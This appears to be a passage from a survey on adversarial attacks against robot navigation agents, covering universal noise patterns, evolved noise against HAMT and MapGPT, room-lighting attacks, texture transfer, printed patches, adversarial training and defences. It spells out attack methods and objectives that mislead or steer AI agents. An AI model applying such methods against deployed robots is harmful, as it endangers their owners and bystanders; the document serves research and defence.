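Pasting can still be enough to train a backdoor. The agents that He and colleagues trained on pasted photographs also stopped at the real yoga ball, painting and door in the scanned buildings. With a readable sign, the attacker does no such training on the target model, and the words must be legible from wherever the robot is.

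## Point-goal navigation, whole-frame noise and room lighting

An agent in point-goal navigation has the coordinates of its goal and usually of its own position, so it uses its camera mainly to find floor it can drive on. It does not need to read signs or recognise objects such as a yoga ball.

No published experiment appears to have attacked a point-goal agent with an altered texture or an added object. The closest experiment added noise to the camera stream instead. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that research on attacks against navigation agents was still fairly limited, so the gap may reflect the small size of the field more than the agents' resistance to attack.

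### What a point-goal agent needs to see

Savva and colleagues trained point-goal agents with different sensors for 75 million steps each. Every agent had access to its own position. The table shows how often the agents reached the goal in new buildings from Matterport3D and from Gibson, another collection of scans.

| Other sensors | Gibson | Matterport3D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% |
| Colour camera | 64% | 42% |
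| Colour camera and depth | 80% | 53% |
| Depth | 89% | 69% |

A colour camera helped very little, and adding one to a depth sensor made the agent perform worse. Savva and colleagues attribute this to the task requiring only reasoning about free space, which a depth sensor measures directly. Colours differ so much between houses that an agent can easily learn quirks of its training buildings instead.

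*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) tested a blind agent that sensed only its own movement. It reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in new buildings, with up to 2,000 steps per episode instead of the 500 that Savva and colleagues allowed. The agent followed walls, and its memory registered a collision when a forward step moved it less than expected. An agent with a depth camera had about the same success rate, 94.0%, but took shorter routes, with an SPL of 83.0% compared with 62.9% for the blind agent.

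Although sight adds so little, an attack on it may do more than force a detour, because agents trained with a camera don't seem to fall back on feeling their way along the walls when the camera becomes unreliable. In *RobustNav*, Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) degraded the colour images of trained agents with faults such as poor light or dirt on the lens, without an attacker, and left the depth images clean. The table gives success rates at the worst severity.

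| Colour images | Point goal, colour only | Point goal, colour and depth | Object goal, colour only | Object goal, colour and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.82% | 98.54% | 31.05% | 35.62% |
| Low light | 94.36% | 99.45% | 10.78% | 21.64% |
| Speckle noise | 67.42% | 98.73% | 9.04% | 18.63% |
| Spatter on the lens | 33.58% | 98.91% | 6.76% | 21.10% |

With spatter on the lens, the colour-only agent reached its goal in a third of episodes, far less often than an agent trained without any camera. A texture could plausibly harm the colour-only agent too, for example by making a cupboard look like a doorway. But the cupboard leaves the picture when the agent turns away, while spatter covers part of every frame. A texture can also change only colours, and colour changes had almost no effect on an agent with clean depth input.

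Stopping is also harder to attack in point-goal navigation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that stopping too early was a significant problem only in object search. A point-goal agent can use the coordinates to check whether it has arrived, so the kind of texture that stopped HAMT at a sofa would have much less influence on when it stops.

All of this depends on the position sensor. Without it, an agent has to estimate its own movement, typically from successive images, so visual errors lead to errors in its estimated position. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested the winner of the 2020 Habitat point-goal challenge. Under ideal conditions, degraded colours significantly hurt only the colour version. Under the challenge's noisier conditions, the version with depth got worse as well. An agent without a position sensor would be the natural target for anyone trying a texture attack on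 point-goal navigation.

### One noise pattern on every frame

In *Consistent Attack*, Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2023) computed a single noise pattern and added it to every frame a point-goal agent received. They attacked two of the trained agents released with Habitat, one with a colour camera and one with a depth sensor, and had the weights of both.

Researchers had already used this kind of fixed pattern, known as a universal adversarial perturbation, against image classifiers. The ordinary way to compute one for an agent is to record frames from undisturbed runs and look for a pattern that, on average over those frames, makes the agent's preferred action less likely. But once the pattern is in place, the agent goes to other parts of the building and sees frames that weren't recorded. The average also gives every action equal weight, though a wrong turn into a dead end does far more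 harm than a slightly crooked step.

Ying and colleagues correct both by adapting a standard result from reinforcement learning. Let $U(\delta)$ be the total reward the agent can expect when pattern $\delta$ covers its frames. Then

$$\nabla_\delta U\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q_\delta(s,a)\,\nabla_\delta\ln\pi(a\mid s+\delta)\,\big].$$

Here $s$ is a clean frame, $a$ is the action the agent chooses when it sees $s+\delta$, and $Q_\delta(s,a)$ is the reward it can expect from then on. The frames come from runs with the noise already applied. The attacker updates $\delta$ by gradient descent, which makes the agent less likely to choose actions with high expected reward.

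The two versions of the attack estimate $Q_\delta$ differently. Reward UAP uses the rewards the agent collects in the rest of the run, or the agent's own estimate of them. In Habitat these rewards depend on the distance to the goal, which an attacker may not know. Trajectory UAP needs only a record of whether the agent arrived. In a successful run of $T$ steps, the action at step $t$ gets the weight $\gamma^{T-t}$, where $\gamma$ is a number just below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, the last action has a weight of 1 and one taken 50 steps earlier about 0.61. Every action in a failed run gets zero, so the attack learns only from successful runs, which become rarer as it improves.

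The next table gives the share of episodes in which the agent reached its goal. Each attack used only five sampled runs to compute its pattern.

| Noise | Colour, Habitat test scenes | Colour, Gibson | Colour, Matterport3D | Depth, Habitat test scenes | Depth, Gibson | Depth, Matterport3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 83% | 51% | 93% | 92% | 80% |
| Ordinary universal pattern | 13% | 5% | 0% | 48% | 44% | 4% |
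| Reward UAP | 16% | 2% | 1% | 49% | 9% | 2% |
| Trajectory UAP | 5% | 1% | 2% | 49% | 5% | 1% |

The new methods clearly beat the ordinary pattern only against the depth agent on Gibson. In most other cases, the ordinary pattern left almost no room for improvement. On the Habitat test scenes, all three attacks did equally well against the depth agent with five sampled runs. With 15 runs, Reward UAP cut the agent's success rate to 16%, while it stayed at 47% and 49% under the other two. Accounting for the sequence of actions seems to help, but only with enough data.

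Most of these success rates are far below what Savva and colleagues' agents achieved without a camera. The comparison is rough because the test episodes and training differ, but losing useful information can't by itself explain why an agent reaches the goal in only 1% of episodes. The noise must also be causing it to take wrong actions, perhaps by making open floor look blocked.

Ying and colleagues set the typical size of the colour noise at 0.5 per colour value but don't give the scale, so it is unclear how visible the noise would be. It would be obvious on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is half the full range, but invisible on a scale from 0 to 255, where it is half of one brightness level. They also give no results for random noise of the same size. If the scale is 0 to 1, a good part of the damage to the colour agent could come from loss of image quality, since random speckle alone reduced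 the performance of Chattopadhyay and colleagues' agent by about 31 points. The depth noise, at 0.03, is much smaller than 0.5 on the same scale, and its advantage over the ordinary pattern on Gibson is good evidence that its design matters.

Ying and colleagues suggest that a patch stuck on the sensor could produce such a pattern. But a patch on the lens would be so far out of focus that its fine detail would blur, and it couldn't add chosen distances to a depth image. Yang and colleagues assume that an attacker would have to go through the robot's software instead.

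### Noise evolved for one instruction

Li and Jiang also put one pattern on every frame of an episode, but they find it without gradients and compute a new one for each instruction. AdvNav uses Perlin noise, a smooth kind of random pattern that looks like haze or dust on the lens. A few numbers determine the whole pattern, which keeps the search small.

The attack starts with no noise. In each round, it adds ten candidate patterns separately to the noise accumulated so far and runs the complete episode with each. If any candidate makes the attack stronger, the attack keeps the best one in the accumulated noise. Otherwise it leaves the noise unchanged and tries subtracting patterns in the next round. It then recombines and randomly mutates the two best candidates to produce the next ten.

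The difficulty is to tell which candidates are promising when the agent still arrives with all of them. Li and Jiang score the route by how much farther from the goal the agent ends and how much its SPL falls. They also add up, over all steps,

$$R=\sum_t\left(z_t^{\mathrm{sec}}-z_t^{\mathrm{opt}}\right),$$

where $z_t^{\mathrm{opt}}$ is the agent's probability for the correct move and $z_t^{\mathrm{sec}}$ its probability for the likeliest wrong one. Suppose the agent gives the correct doorway 0.7 and another doorway 0.2, so that this step contributes −0.5. If a candidate changes these to 0.5 and 0.4, the contribution rises to −0.1. The agent still takes the correct doorway, but the attacker knows the search is heading the right way. Candidates that have already pushed the agent off its route rank above those that have only made it less sure.

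Besides the probabilities, this black-box attacker knows which move is correct, receives the final navigation scores, and can restart the same episode up to 200 times. In a smaller test on HAMT, the attack succeeded in 47.87% of cases with all this feedback, 45.74% with the probabilities but not the route score, and 30.85% with the route score alone. Random search succeeded in 23.40%. Most of the benefit of the feedback comes from the probabilities.

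The main test on HAMT used 2,349 Room-to-Room instructions in buildings the agent had not trained in. The MapGPT test used 165 of them. The table gives attack success rates, which count only instructions that the agent completes on clean frames.

| Change to every frame | HAMT | MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | MapGPT with GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | 7.67% | 48.60% | 55.26% |
| Black patch in the best position | 38.74% | 17.78% | 27.40% |
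| Tuned Gaussian noise | 19.10% | 58.76% | 76.92% |
| AdvNav | 49.70% | 65.96% | 87.30% |

On HAMT, AdvNav also cut SPL from 57.69% to 29.35% and left the agent 6.05 m from the goal on average instead of 3.94 m. The attack took about seven rounds of 32 seconds each per instruction, or less than four minutes.

The MapGPT figures are harder to interpret. The GPT-4V percentages fit 63 clean successes out of 165 for AdvNav, 73 for the black patch and 76 for the brightness shift, and no single number fits all three. The Qwen3-VL percentages vary in the same way. MapGPT evidently succeeds on somewhat different instructions each time it runs, so it will sometimes fail on a second attempt with no attack at all. If it had a 20% chance of failing on each repeat, it would fail at least once in ten repeats 89% of the time. AdvNav runs the agent dozens of times, so unless Li and Jiang confirmed each failure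 with further runs, some of the failures they attribute to the attack may have happened by chance. They report no control in which MapGPT repeats the clean episode as often. The paper also doesn't explain how they obtained probabilities from a model that replies in text.

HAMT always takes its most probable move, so this problem doesn't affect the 49.70% figure. It is the more reliable result, though the lowest of the three.

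The black patch is the change most like an altered object, since it affects only one region of the view. It was the second most effective attack on HAMT and the least effective on both versions of MapGPT. Perhaps a large model can navigate using the rest of the image. This result may not apply to altered furniture, because a chair that looks like a table gives the model false information, while a black patch only hides things.

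### Dimming and switching the lights

An attacker who controls the room lighting can change an agent's whole view without access to its camera stream. In *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) attacked two agents this way in simulated homes. The agents were SPOC, which was trained to imitate shortest paths, and FLaRe, a version of SPOC trained further with reinforcement learning. The tasks were to find an object, find and pick up an object, and visit every room.

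Their static attack picks one brightness for the whole episode. It runs the agent with the light slightly brighter and slightly darker, and moves towards whichever setting gives the larger value of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{t}{T}\,d_t,$$

where $d_t$ is the agent's distance from the goal at step $t$ of $T$. The weights grow because an agent can usually correct an early mistake. In an episode of 100 steps, being 3 m away counts as 0.6 at step 20 and 2.7 at step 90. Occasionally the search moves the other way, so that it doesn't get stuck. It ends as soon as the agent fails.

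The dynamic attack starts from that brightness and switches the light on and off. At every step, it computes the agent's next action with the light on and with it off, and switches the light if that would leave the agent facing at a larger angle away from the goal. The angle ignores walls, so in a house where the way to the goal leads through a door on the other side, this rule could even help the agent.

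The table gives the share of normally successful episodes that failed under attack. Li and colleagues built the wall-texture attack themselves as a comparison, using a genetic algorithm without the model's weights.

| Agent and task | Random brightness | Wall textures | Static light | Static light and switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, find object | 23.23% | 54.90% | 60.38% | 96.23% |
| SPOC, fetch object | 75.00% | 87.50% | 100% | 100% |
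| SPOC, visit rooms | 23.75% | 50.62% | 52.44% | 70.73% |
| FLaRe, find object | 12.20% | 37.57% | 47.27% | 52.73% |
| FLaRe, fetch object | 17.27% | 53.98% | 68.81% | 93.58% |
| FLaRe, visit rooms | 15.08% | 45.53% | 57.48% | 74.80% |

The 100% for SPOC probably comes from very few episodes. The other two rates in that row are consistent with samples of 8, 16 or 24 episodes, which would mean that SPOC seldom fetched anything successfully in the first place. Fetching also requires grasping, so some of those failures may be unrelated to navigation.

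The static results raise the same doubt as MapGPT's. These agents choose their actions partly at random, and SPOC's object-search rates are consistent with 99, 102 or 106 normal successes, depending on the attack. The static search tries several brightness levels and stops at the first failure. FLaRe failed in 12.20% of object searches at one random brightness. Five independent tries at that rate would produce at least one failure in about 48% of episodes, close to the static attack's 47.27%. The tries are not fully independent, because some episodes are harder than others. Even so, the search may be no better than trying the same number of random brightness levels.

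Li and colleagues' motivating experiment has a similar weakness. SPOC's success rate in object search varied by nearly ten percentage points over 21 brightness levels, with no clear trend. With 200 episodes per level and a rate of about 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a gap that size between the best and worst levels could well be chance. *RobustNav* gives better evidence that light matters, since severe darkness cut the success rate of its colour-only object-search agent by two-thirds.

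Switching the lights had a clear effect, but only part of it came from the timing. For comparison, Li and colleagues also switched the lights at random moments, the same number of times per episode.

| Agent and task | Random moments | Chosen moments |
|---|---|---|
| SPOC, find object | 85.85% | 96.23% |
| SPOC, visit rooms | 69.51% | 70.73% |
| FLaRe, find object | 47.88% | 52.73% |
| FLaRe, fetch object | 74.31% | 93.58% |
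| FLaRe, visit rooms | 70.08% | 74.80% |

Choosing when to switch the light raised the failure rate by 10 percentage points for SPOC's object search and 19 for FLaRe's fetching, and by at most five in the other cases. The number of switches often mattered more. In SPOC's object search, the failure rate was 65.09% with three switches and 96.23% with no limit. A light that switches on and off so often would be unusual in a home, and anyone there would notice it.

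Switching the light once substantially increased failures in some cases, raising FLaRe's failure rate from 68.81% to 84.40% in fetching and from 57.48% to 68.50% in visiting rooms. A visitor could easily flip a switch once, but choosing the best moment would be much harder, because the attacker would have to know the robot's position and heading and how it would act if the light changed. In practice, the attacker would need to run a copy of the agent in a model of the house. The experiments also assume one lamp that lights everything equally, whereas a real home has windows and several lamps.

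### Are strange textures too rare to matter?

Li and colleagues chose lighting because they think a robot's failures in front of optimised textures have limited practical relevance. Such textures look highly unusual, and a robot is very unlikely to come across one in an ordinary home. This objection also appears in the abstract of the CVPR 2026 version of *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*.

A company that wants to know how often its robot will get lost in customers' homes should test dim rooms and sudden changes of light before computed patterns on sofas, because those patterns rarely occur by accident. That rarity doesn't matter in a deliberate attack, because the attacker supplies the pattern and needs to alter only one sofa on a busy route.

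An attacker does need to be able to make the object. The best evidence on this comes from robot arms. *Beyond the Patch* describes textures that were computed in simulation under varied lighting and then put on real cubes and cylinders. It reports that the attack kept working when the object was moved during the task or when 40% to 70% of it was hidden. Nobody has shown the same for a navigating robot, and this is a more serious gap in the case against textures than their rarity.

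Rarity does affect how noticeable an attack is. A guest may remark on a sofa with a garish pattern but is unlikely to notice a dim lamp. The static lighting attack is the least conspicuous of the attacks here, but its advantage over random brightness is also among the least certain.

Li and colleagues made the wall textures in their own comparison without the model's weights, which weakens another of their criticisms, that texture attacks require those weights. The textures caused failures in 37.57% to 87.50% of normally successful episodes. Repeated tries may have inflated these figures too, and walls are far larger than a sofa, but a texture search without gradients is evidently feasible.

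### What each attacker controls

| | Fixed noise | AdvNav | Room lighting | Altered object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the episode affected | Every frame | Every frame | Every frame, or every frame after a switch | Frames that show the object |
| Access to the model | Weights | Move probabilities and repeated runs | Position, heading and repeated runs | Usually weights |
| Access during the attack | Camera stream | Camera stream | Lamps | None, once the object is in place |
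| Prepared for | Any episode | One instruction | One episode | One object, often with several routes |
| Timing | None | None | Chosen step by step when switching | Set by where the object stands |

Noise and lighting give an attacker a great advantage because the agent can't avoid them by looking elsewhere. An agent that turns away from an altered sofa gets clean images, but a fixed noise pattern also disturbs every frame the agent uses to recover. A high success rate for whole-frame noise is therefore poor evidence that an altered object could achieve the same.

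An altered object makes up for this by working unattended. Once a patch like Chen and colleagues' is in place, nobody has to intercept the video or watch the robot. The attacker can control the timing only through where they put the object. In one of Liu and colleagues' houses, for example, the agent did not stop until its twelfth planning decision. If the object is in a corridor that every route passes through, the attacker can predict fairly well when the robot will see it, without needing to control the lights.

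## Whether the attacks carry over, and what training against them achieves

An attacker who leaves an altered sofa in a corridor can't adjust it for each robot that passes, so the texture has to work on images, agents and routes that differ from the ones used to compute it. Researchers have tested several of these differences in simulation, mostly one at a time.

### A different renderer

When Liu and colleagues loaded their altered houses into the original OpenGL renderer for EQA-v1, the textures still made the agents answer wrongly, but less often than in the neural renderer. The paper shows this drop in effectiveness only in charts and gives no number for it.

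The paper suggests three reasons for the loss. The OpenGL renderer reads textures from JPG files, and JPG compression removes fine colour variation that an optimised pattern may depend on. The two renderers also have different settings, so they draw the same scene slightly differently. The optimisation may also have overfitted, finding a pattern that relies on quirks of the neural renderer, or underfitted, stopping before it found a strong pattern.

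The experiments don't separate these explanations. Compressing the textures as JPGs and loading them back into the neural renderer would have isolated the effect of compression. The distinction matters for a physical attack because someone who prints a texture can skip the compression but can't avoid the difference between a renderer and a real room.

Liu and colleagues take the result as a sign that the attack could work in the physical world, since non-differentiable renderers can model rich lighting and light reflected between surfaces. That argument is weak for House3D, whose images are easy to tell from photographs.

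The patches that Chen and colleagues computed in Mitsuba 3 also kept some of their effect in Habitat. The researchers never ran the agent on images rendered in Mitsuba, so it is unknown how much of the effect was lost. Yang and colleagues computed and tested their textures in PyTorch3D, so their results involve no change of renderer.

### Other agents and image encoders

Liu and colleagues took textures computed against PACMAN and tested them on several variants of it. NAV-GRU uses a different type of recurrent unit in its navigator, and VIS-VGG uses VGG, a standard image-recognition network, to process images. The table gives results for agents that start 50 actions from the target.

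| Agent | Answer accuracy, unaltered | Answer accuracy, altered | Final distance, unaltered | Final distance, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACMAN | 39.94% | 3.42% | 3.82 m | 5.58 m |
| NAV-GRU | 38.26% | 5.15% | 3.92 m | 5.42 m |
| VIS-VGG | 37.84% | 4.29% | 3.67 m | 5.62 m |

The attack is almost as effective on NAV-GRU as on PACMAN, but NAV-GRU's answer accuracy may hardly test transfer. The two models differ only in their navigators. If they share an answering module, the textures were computed against the same network that produced NAV-GRU's answers. The distances are better evidence of transfer because they depend on the navigator's decisions.

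VIS-VGG is the more useful test of whether the attacks on answers transfer, since it has a different image encoder. However, it presumably learned from the same synthetic houses and the same few furniture models, and may have picked up the same cues. MeshAdv, an older attack on static scenes, transferred just as well, reducing accuracy at 30 actions to 15.34% for PACMAN and 15.24% for VIS-VGG. The good transfer is therefore probably due more to the similarity between these agents than to the spatiotemporal method.

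Xie and colleagues tested their altered objects across larger changes, first by swapping the image encoder within one vision-language model. For CLIP, they used two vision transformers of different sizes. For LSeg, which labels every pixel using words, they used a vision transformer and ResNet101, an older convolutional design. The attack's performance fell by at most 25.0%. If that decline is relative, an attack that worked 80% of the time on one encoder would still work at least 60% of the time on the other.

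They also tested the same objects in different scene datasets, where the largest decline was 7.9%. They point out that different datasets for the same object amount to different views, so the result supports their claim that the pattern works from many angles. It doesn't show that the attack transfers to new buildings, or that an attacker could prepare a pattern for one chair and use it on another.

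The attack lost much more of its effectiveness when the target agent used a different vision-language model. Xie and colleagues report that it still worked about as well as the best competing attack did with full access to the model. That performance was fairly easy to match, because the competing attacks were poorly suited to these agents.

An attacker who knows which family of models a robot uses may therefore succeed without knowing the exact weights, but one who has to guess the family would do much worse. Yang et al. and Chen et al. each attacked only one agent, so it is unknown whether their textures would work on others.

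### New questions, starting points and routes

Liu and colleagues tested PACMAN on new episodes by keeping the altered houses and changing either the question or the agent's starting point. They measured its answer accuracy on 99 questions in five houses.

| Condition | 10 actions | 30 actions | 50 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered objects | 51.42% | 42.68% | 39.15% |
| Original question and start | 6.05% | 3.98% | 3.52% |
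| New question | 10.17% | 8.13% | 7.98% |
| New start | 8.19% | 7.26% | 7.14% |

The attack remained very strong. With 99 questions, a difference of four percentage points is about four answers, so the attack may have weakened slightly or not at all.

The new questions were still about the same object, though. In the paper's example, the textures are computed for the question "What is the color of the table in the living-room?" and tested on a question about what stands next to that table, so the agent has to look at much the same furniture for both. A question about a bed in another room would be a harder test of the attack.

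The new starting points were 2.47 m from the old ones on average, and 45% were in a different room. This change may also make less difference than one would expect, because PACMAN answers from its last five frames. If it finds the table, those frames show the table and its surroundings wherever it started. The route matters more for textures that make the agent stop on its way, but this experiment reports only answers.

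The experiments by Yang and colleagues are more informative about routes, because HAMT stores its observations from before it reached the altered object. Their textures designed to send the agent to a chosen place also keep it from the user's destination, and the table shows how well that disruption carries over.

| Episodes | R2R, unaltered | R2R, altered | Relative fall | RxR, unaltered | RxR, altered | Relative fall |
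|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to compute the texture | 91.35% | 46.11% | 50% | 63.17% | 24.47% | 61% |
| Used to choose the final version | 91.33% | 55.46% | 39% | 62.90% | 29.86% | 53% |
| New | 82.42% | 53.85% | 35% | 59.06% | 25.59% | 57% |

On RxR, the disruption carries over almost in full. On R2R, it weakens by about a third, mostly between the first two rows. HAMT had trained on the episodes in both of those rows, so that drop comes from using the texture on new routes and instructions. The episodes in the last row are new to the agent as well, which makes little further difference.

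### Noise, distortion and brightness

Xie and colleagues also digitally distorted pictures of their altered objects to imitate changes in camera position, distance, light and sensor noise. They report that the attack still worked well under all five distortions. Shearing and random noise weakened it most, while changes in brightness had less effect.

Some of these tests are mild. Scaling the picture to 0.8 of its size corresponds to standing 1.25 times as far away, such as at 2.5 m instead of 2 m. A robot crossing a room sees much larger changes. Shearing slants a flat picture by up to 16 degrees, but unlike a real change of position, it doesn't reveal the side of a chair or hide its front.

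The small effect of brightness is less surprising. Halving every pixel value darkens the pattern and the rest of the chair by the same factor, so their relative contrast stays the same. But multiplying by 1.5 pushes any value above 170 to the maximum of 255, so the pattern disappears in the brightest areas.

Random noise changes neighbouring pixels independently, so it interferes with fine patterns. If the noise level of 0.1 refers to a scale from 0 to 1, it typically shifts a pixel by about 26 brightness levels, close to the attack's limit of 32. An attack that still works under such noise can't depend entirely on exact pixel values. But the tests apply one distortion at a time, while a robot might see the chair from farther away, at an angle and in poor light all at once.

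### Printed objects and real robots

None of the four main studies of altered textures and objects in navigation tested a printed object or a real robot. Yang and colleagues think a physical attack may be possible, because other researchers have made adversarial images that still worked after printing and have moved instruction-following agents from simulators to real robots.

Printing would change the texture's colours, because a printer can't reproduce all of them, and this would matter more than fine defects. A patch 40 cm wide would appear about 52 pixels wide from 3 m away, in a 640-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 79-degree field of view. If the texture has 512 points along each side, each pixel would average roughly 100 of them. This would smooth out small printing errors, but not a colour shift across the whole patch, such as one towards green.

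The room's light then changes the colours again. If a warm lamp gives only 60% as much blue light as red, a blue change of 0.3 in the texture becomes 0.18 at the camera. The camera's automatic white balance may correct some of this, but it adjusts to the whole picture, so the same patch can look different when the robot turns towards a window. Exposure, lens distortion and video compression also alter the image.

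The usual simulations leave out motion blur, because the camera effectively stands still for each picture. If the same camera turns at 30 degrees per second with an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, it rotates by one degree during the picture. This smears the patch by about 7 pixels, or 13% of its width at 3 m. An attacker could include the blur in the optimisation, but this would take longer to compute and probably produce a coarser pattern.

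Printed patterns can disrupt physical robot arms. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed patch 18 cm wide reduced an arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. But the camera hung overhead and the patch faced it almost directly, whereas a patch on a sofa has to work at distances and angles that change as the robot moves.

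Making a real robot do something specific seems harder, as it was in simulation. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes a patch designed to make a robot arm pick up a watch instead of a toy bee. The researchers included perspective changes and colour calibration in the optimisation, and the printed patch worked in 8 of 15 trials. A simpler attack worked in 4 of 15, but the difference could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.26).

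In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), researchers tested a 3D-printed textured sphere with a radius of 3 cm on a two-armed robot. They name printing errors, changing light and camera calibration as obstacles. They report that success rates "dropped by 81.4% and 82.2%" for two models compared with simulation, but also that the attack transferred at rates of 79% to 84%. The figures may mean that about four-fifths of the simulated effect survived, but the wording is too ambiguous to rely on.

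*Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026) reports the navigation experiment closest to a physical test. A small wheeled robot drives along a real corridor using a wide-angle camera, and an operator steers it off course by switching between patches that push it in different directions. The patch covers the central quarter of the image the model receives, and the software evidently adds it after the camera has taken the picture. The attacker therefore needs access to the camera stream, and the experiment doesn't test whether the patch would still work when printed or seen from another angle.

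### Training on altered textures

Adversarial training tries to make an agent resistant by attacking it throughout its training. In general form, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\mathcal{L}(\theta,\,T+\delta)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the agent's weights, $T$ for the original textures, $\delta$ for a change within the permitted set $\Delta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the agent's error. The inner part looks for the most harmful change, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the error under that change. Nobody can find the most harmful change exactly, so a gradient attack stands in for it.

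Liu and colleagues retrained PACMAN this way, with four unaltered and four attacked scenes in each batch. They trained another copy on random Gaussian noise instead of computed textures. They tested on 110 questions in five houses, with the agent starting 10 actions from the target.

| Agent | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with Gaussian noise | Final distance under attack | Final distance with Gaussian noise |
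|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.67% | 22.14% | 1.39 m | 1.20 m |
| Trained on Gaussian noise | 8.49% | 32.90% | 1.32 m | 1.09 m |
| Trained on attacks | 23.56% | 38.87% | 1.17 m | 1.01 m |

Adversarial training made the agent about four times as accurate under attack, but it still answered about three-quarters of the questions incorrectly. Its accuracy was 23.56% on 110 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 32%, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

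The original agent was fragile even without an attacker. With random noise on the objects, it scored 22.14% (the Gaussian column), compared with roughly 50% in unaltered houses in the larger tests. The noise was very strong, with a standard deviation of 0.38, or about 97 brightness levels if the scale runs from 0 to 1. The attack could change the picture by at most 32 levels, yet its computed textures did more damage. After adversarial training, those textures were about as harmful as the noise had been before training.

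An accuracy of 23.56% is also close to the roughly 22% an agent would get by always answering "brown", so part of the improvement could come from the agent ignoring misleading furniture and giving common answers instead. That would be sensible under attack, but it wouldn't mean the agent had learned to recognise the objects.

The paper gives no accuracy for the retrained agents in unaltered houses. Adversarial training often makes a model worse on ordinary inputs, so a robot's owner would need this figure to decide whether the protection is worthwhile. The distances are not very informative at such a short range.

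Liu and colleagues computed new textures against each retrained agent, using its new weights. This is a much better test than reusing textures that the agent has already learned to resist. However, the new textures came from the same method, with the same limit on how much a texture could change, so the test doesn't show whether the agent would resist a more vivid pattern, a solid patch or an object it has never seen. Training can also make the gradients less informative without removing the weakness, so that a gradient attack fails while another kind of search would succeed. Testing the agent with textures computed against a different agent, or with a search that doesn't use gradients, would help rule this out.

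Repeating the experiment on a newer agent could take a long time. Yang and colleagues needed 40 minutes for each R2R texture. At that rate, 1,000 textures would take about 28 days on one graphics processor, and adversarial training needs new textures as the agent's weights change. Using weaker attacks that are faster to compute would shorten the training but might protect the agent less.

### Defences from other fields

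No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test a defence against optimised textures on an indoor navigation agent. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that several defences against patches were designed for images rather than embodied systems.

Some of these defences find the patch and remove it. This could help when a patch on a sofa would otherwise stop or redirect the agent, because the agent can usually navigate without seeing the sofa. It helps less when the patch hides a television, since covering the patch may hide the television too.

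Patch detectors can also miss patterns that blend in. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) compares defences in a driving simulator. Two detectors, retrained on adversarial patches, removed noisy patterns perfectly but failed to detect a mosaic that resembled its environment. One also covered too much of the picture, which made later recognition harder.

Another defence limits how much of the network a patch can influence, by letting each feature depend on only a small window of the picture. If the window is $r$ pixels wide, the patch is $p$ pixels wide and there is a feature every $s$ pixels, the patch affects about

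$$\left(\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right)^2$$

features. Take a picture 192 pixels wide with 24 × 24 = 576 features, where $r$ is 17 and $s$ is 8. A patch 32 pixels wide affects 36 features, or 6%, and the rest can outvote them. But the objects that Yang and colleagues altered had to fill at least 40% of one view. A square object 120 pixels wide fills about that much and affects 289 features, which is half of them. A defence that relies on a majority of clean features can't guarantee the right answer in that case.

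Active defences use the agent's ability to move and look again. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, by Wang and colleagues, describes one that uses feedback from successive views to counter patches in 3D scenes. This suits navigation better than a defence for single pictures, because a pattern may fail from some angles. But the extra looks would take more steps, and the paper tests the defence on face recognition and driving, so its benefit indoors is unknown.

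Islam and colleagues tested their noise-based detector with a language-guided navigation system, but the detector checks for edited images, and a robot's photograph of a repainted chair is unedited.

Work on ordinary faults has gone further. *NavTrust* (2026) tests seven navigation agents with degraded colour images, depth images and instructions, and finds substantial drops in performance. It also compares four ways of making agents more robust and reports improvements on a real mobile robot. Unlike an attacker's texture, however, these faults aren't tailored to the agent. In the test by Liu and colleagues, training on random noise raised accuracy by 11 percentage points under that noise but by only 3 under attack, so an agent that copes well with a dirty lens may still be easy to fool with a computed pattern.
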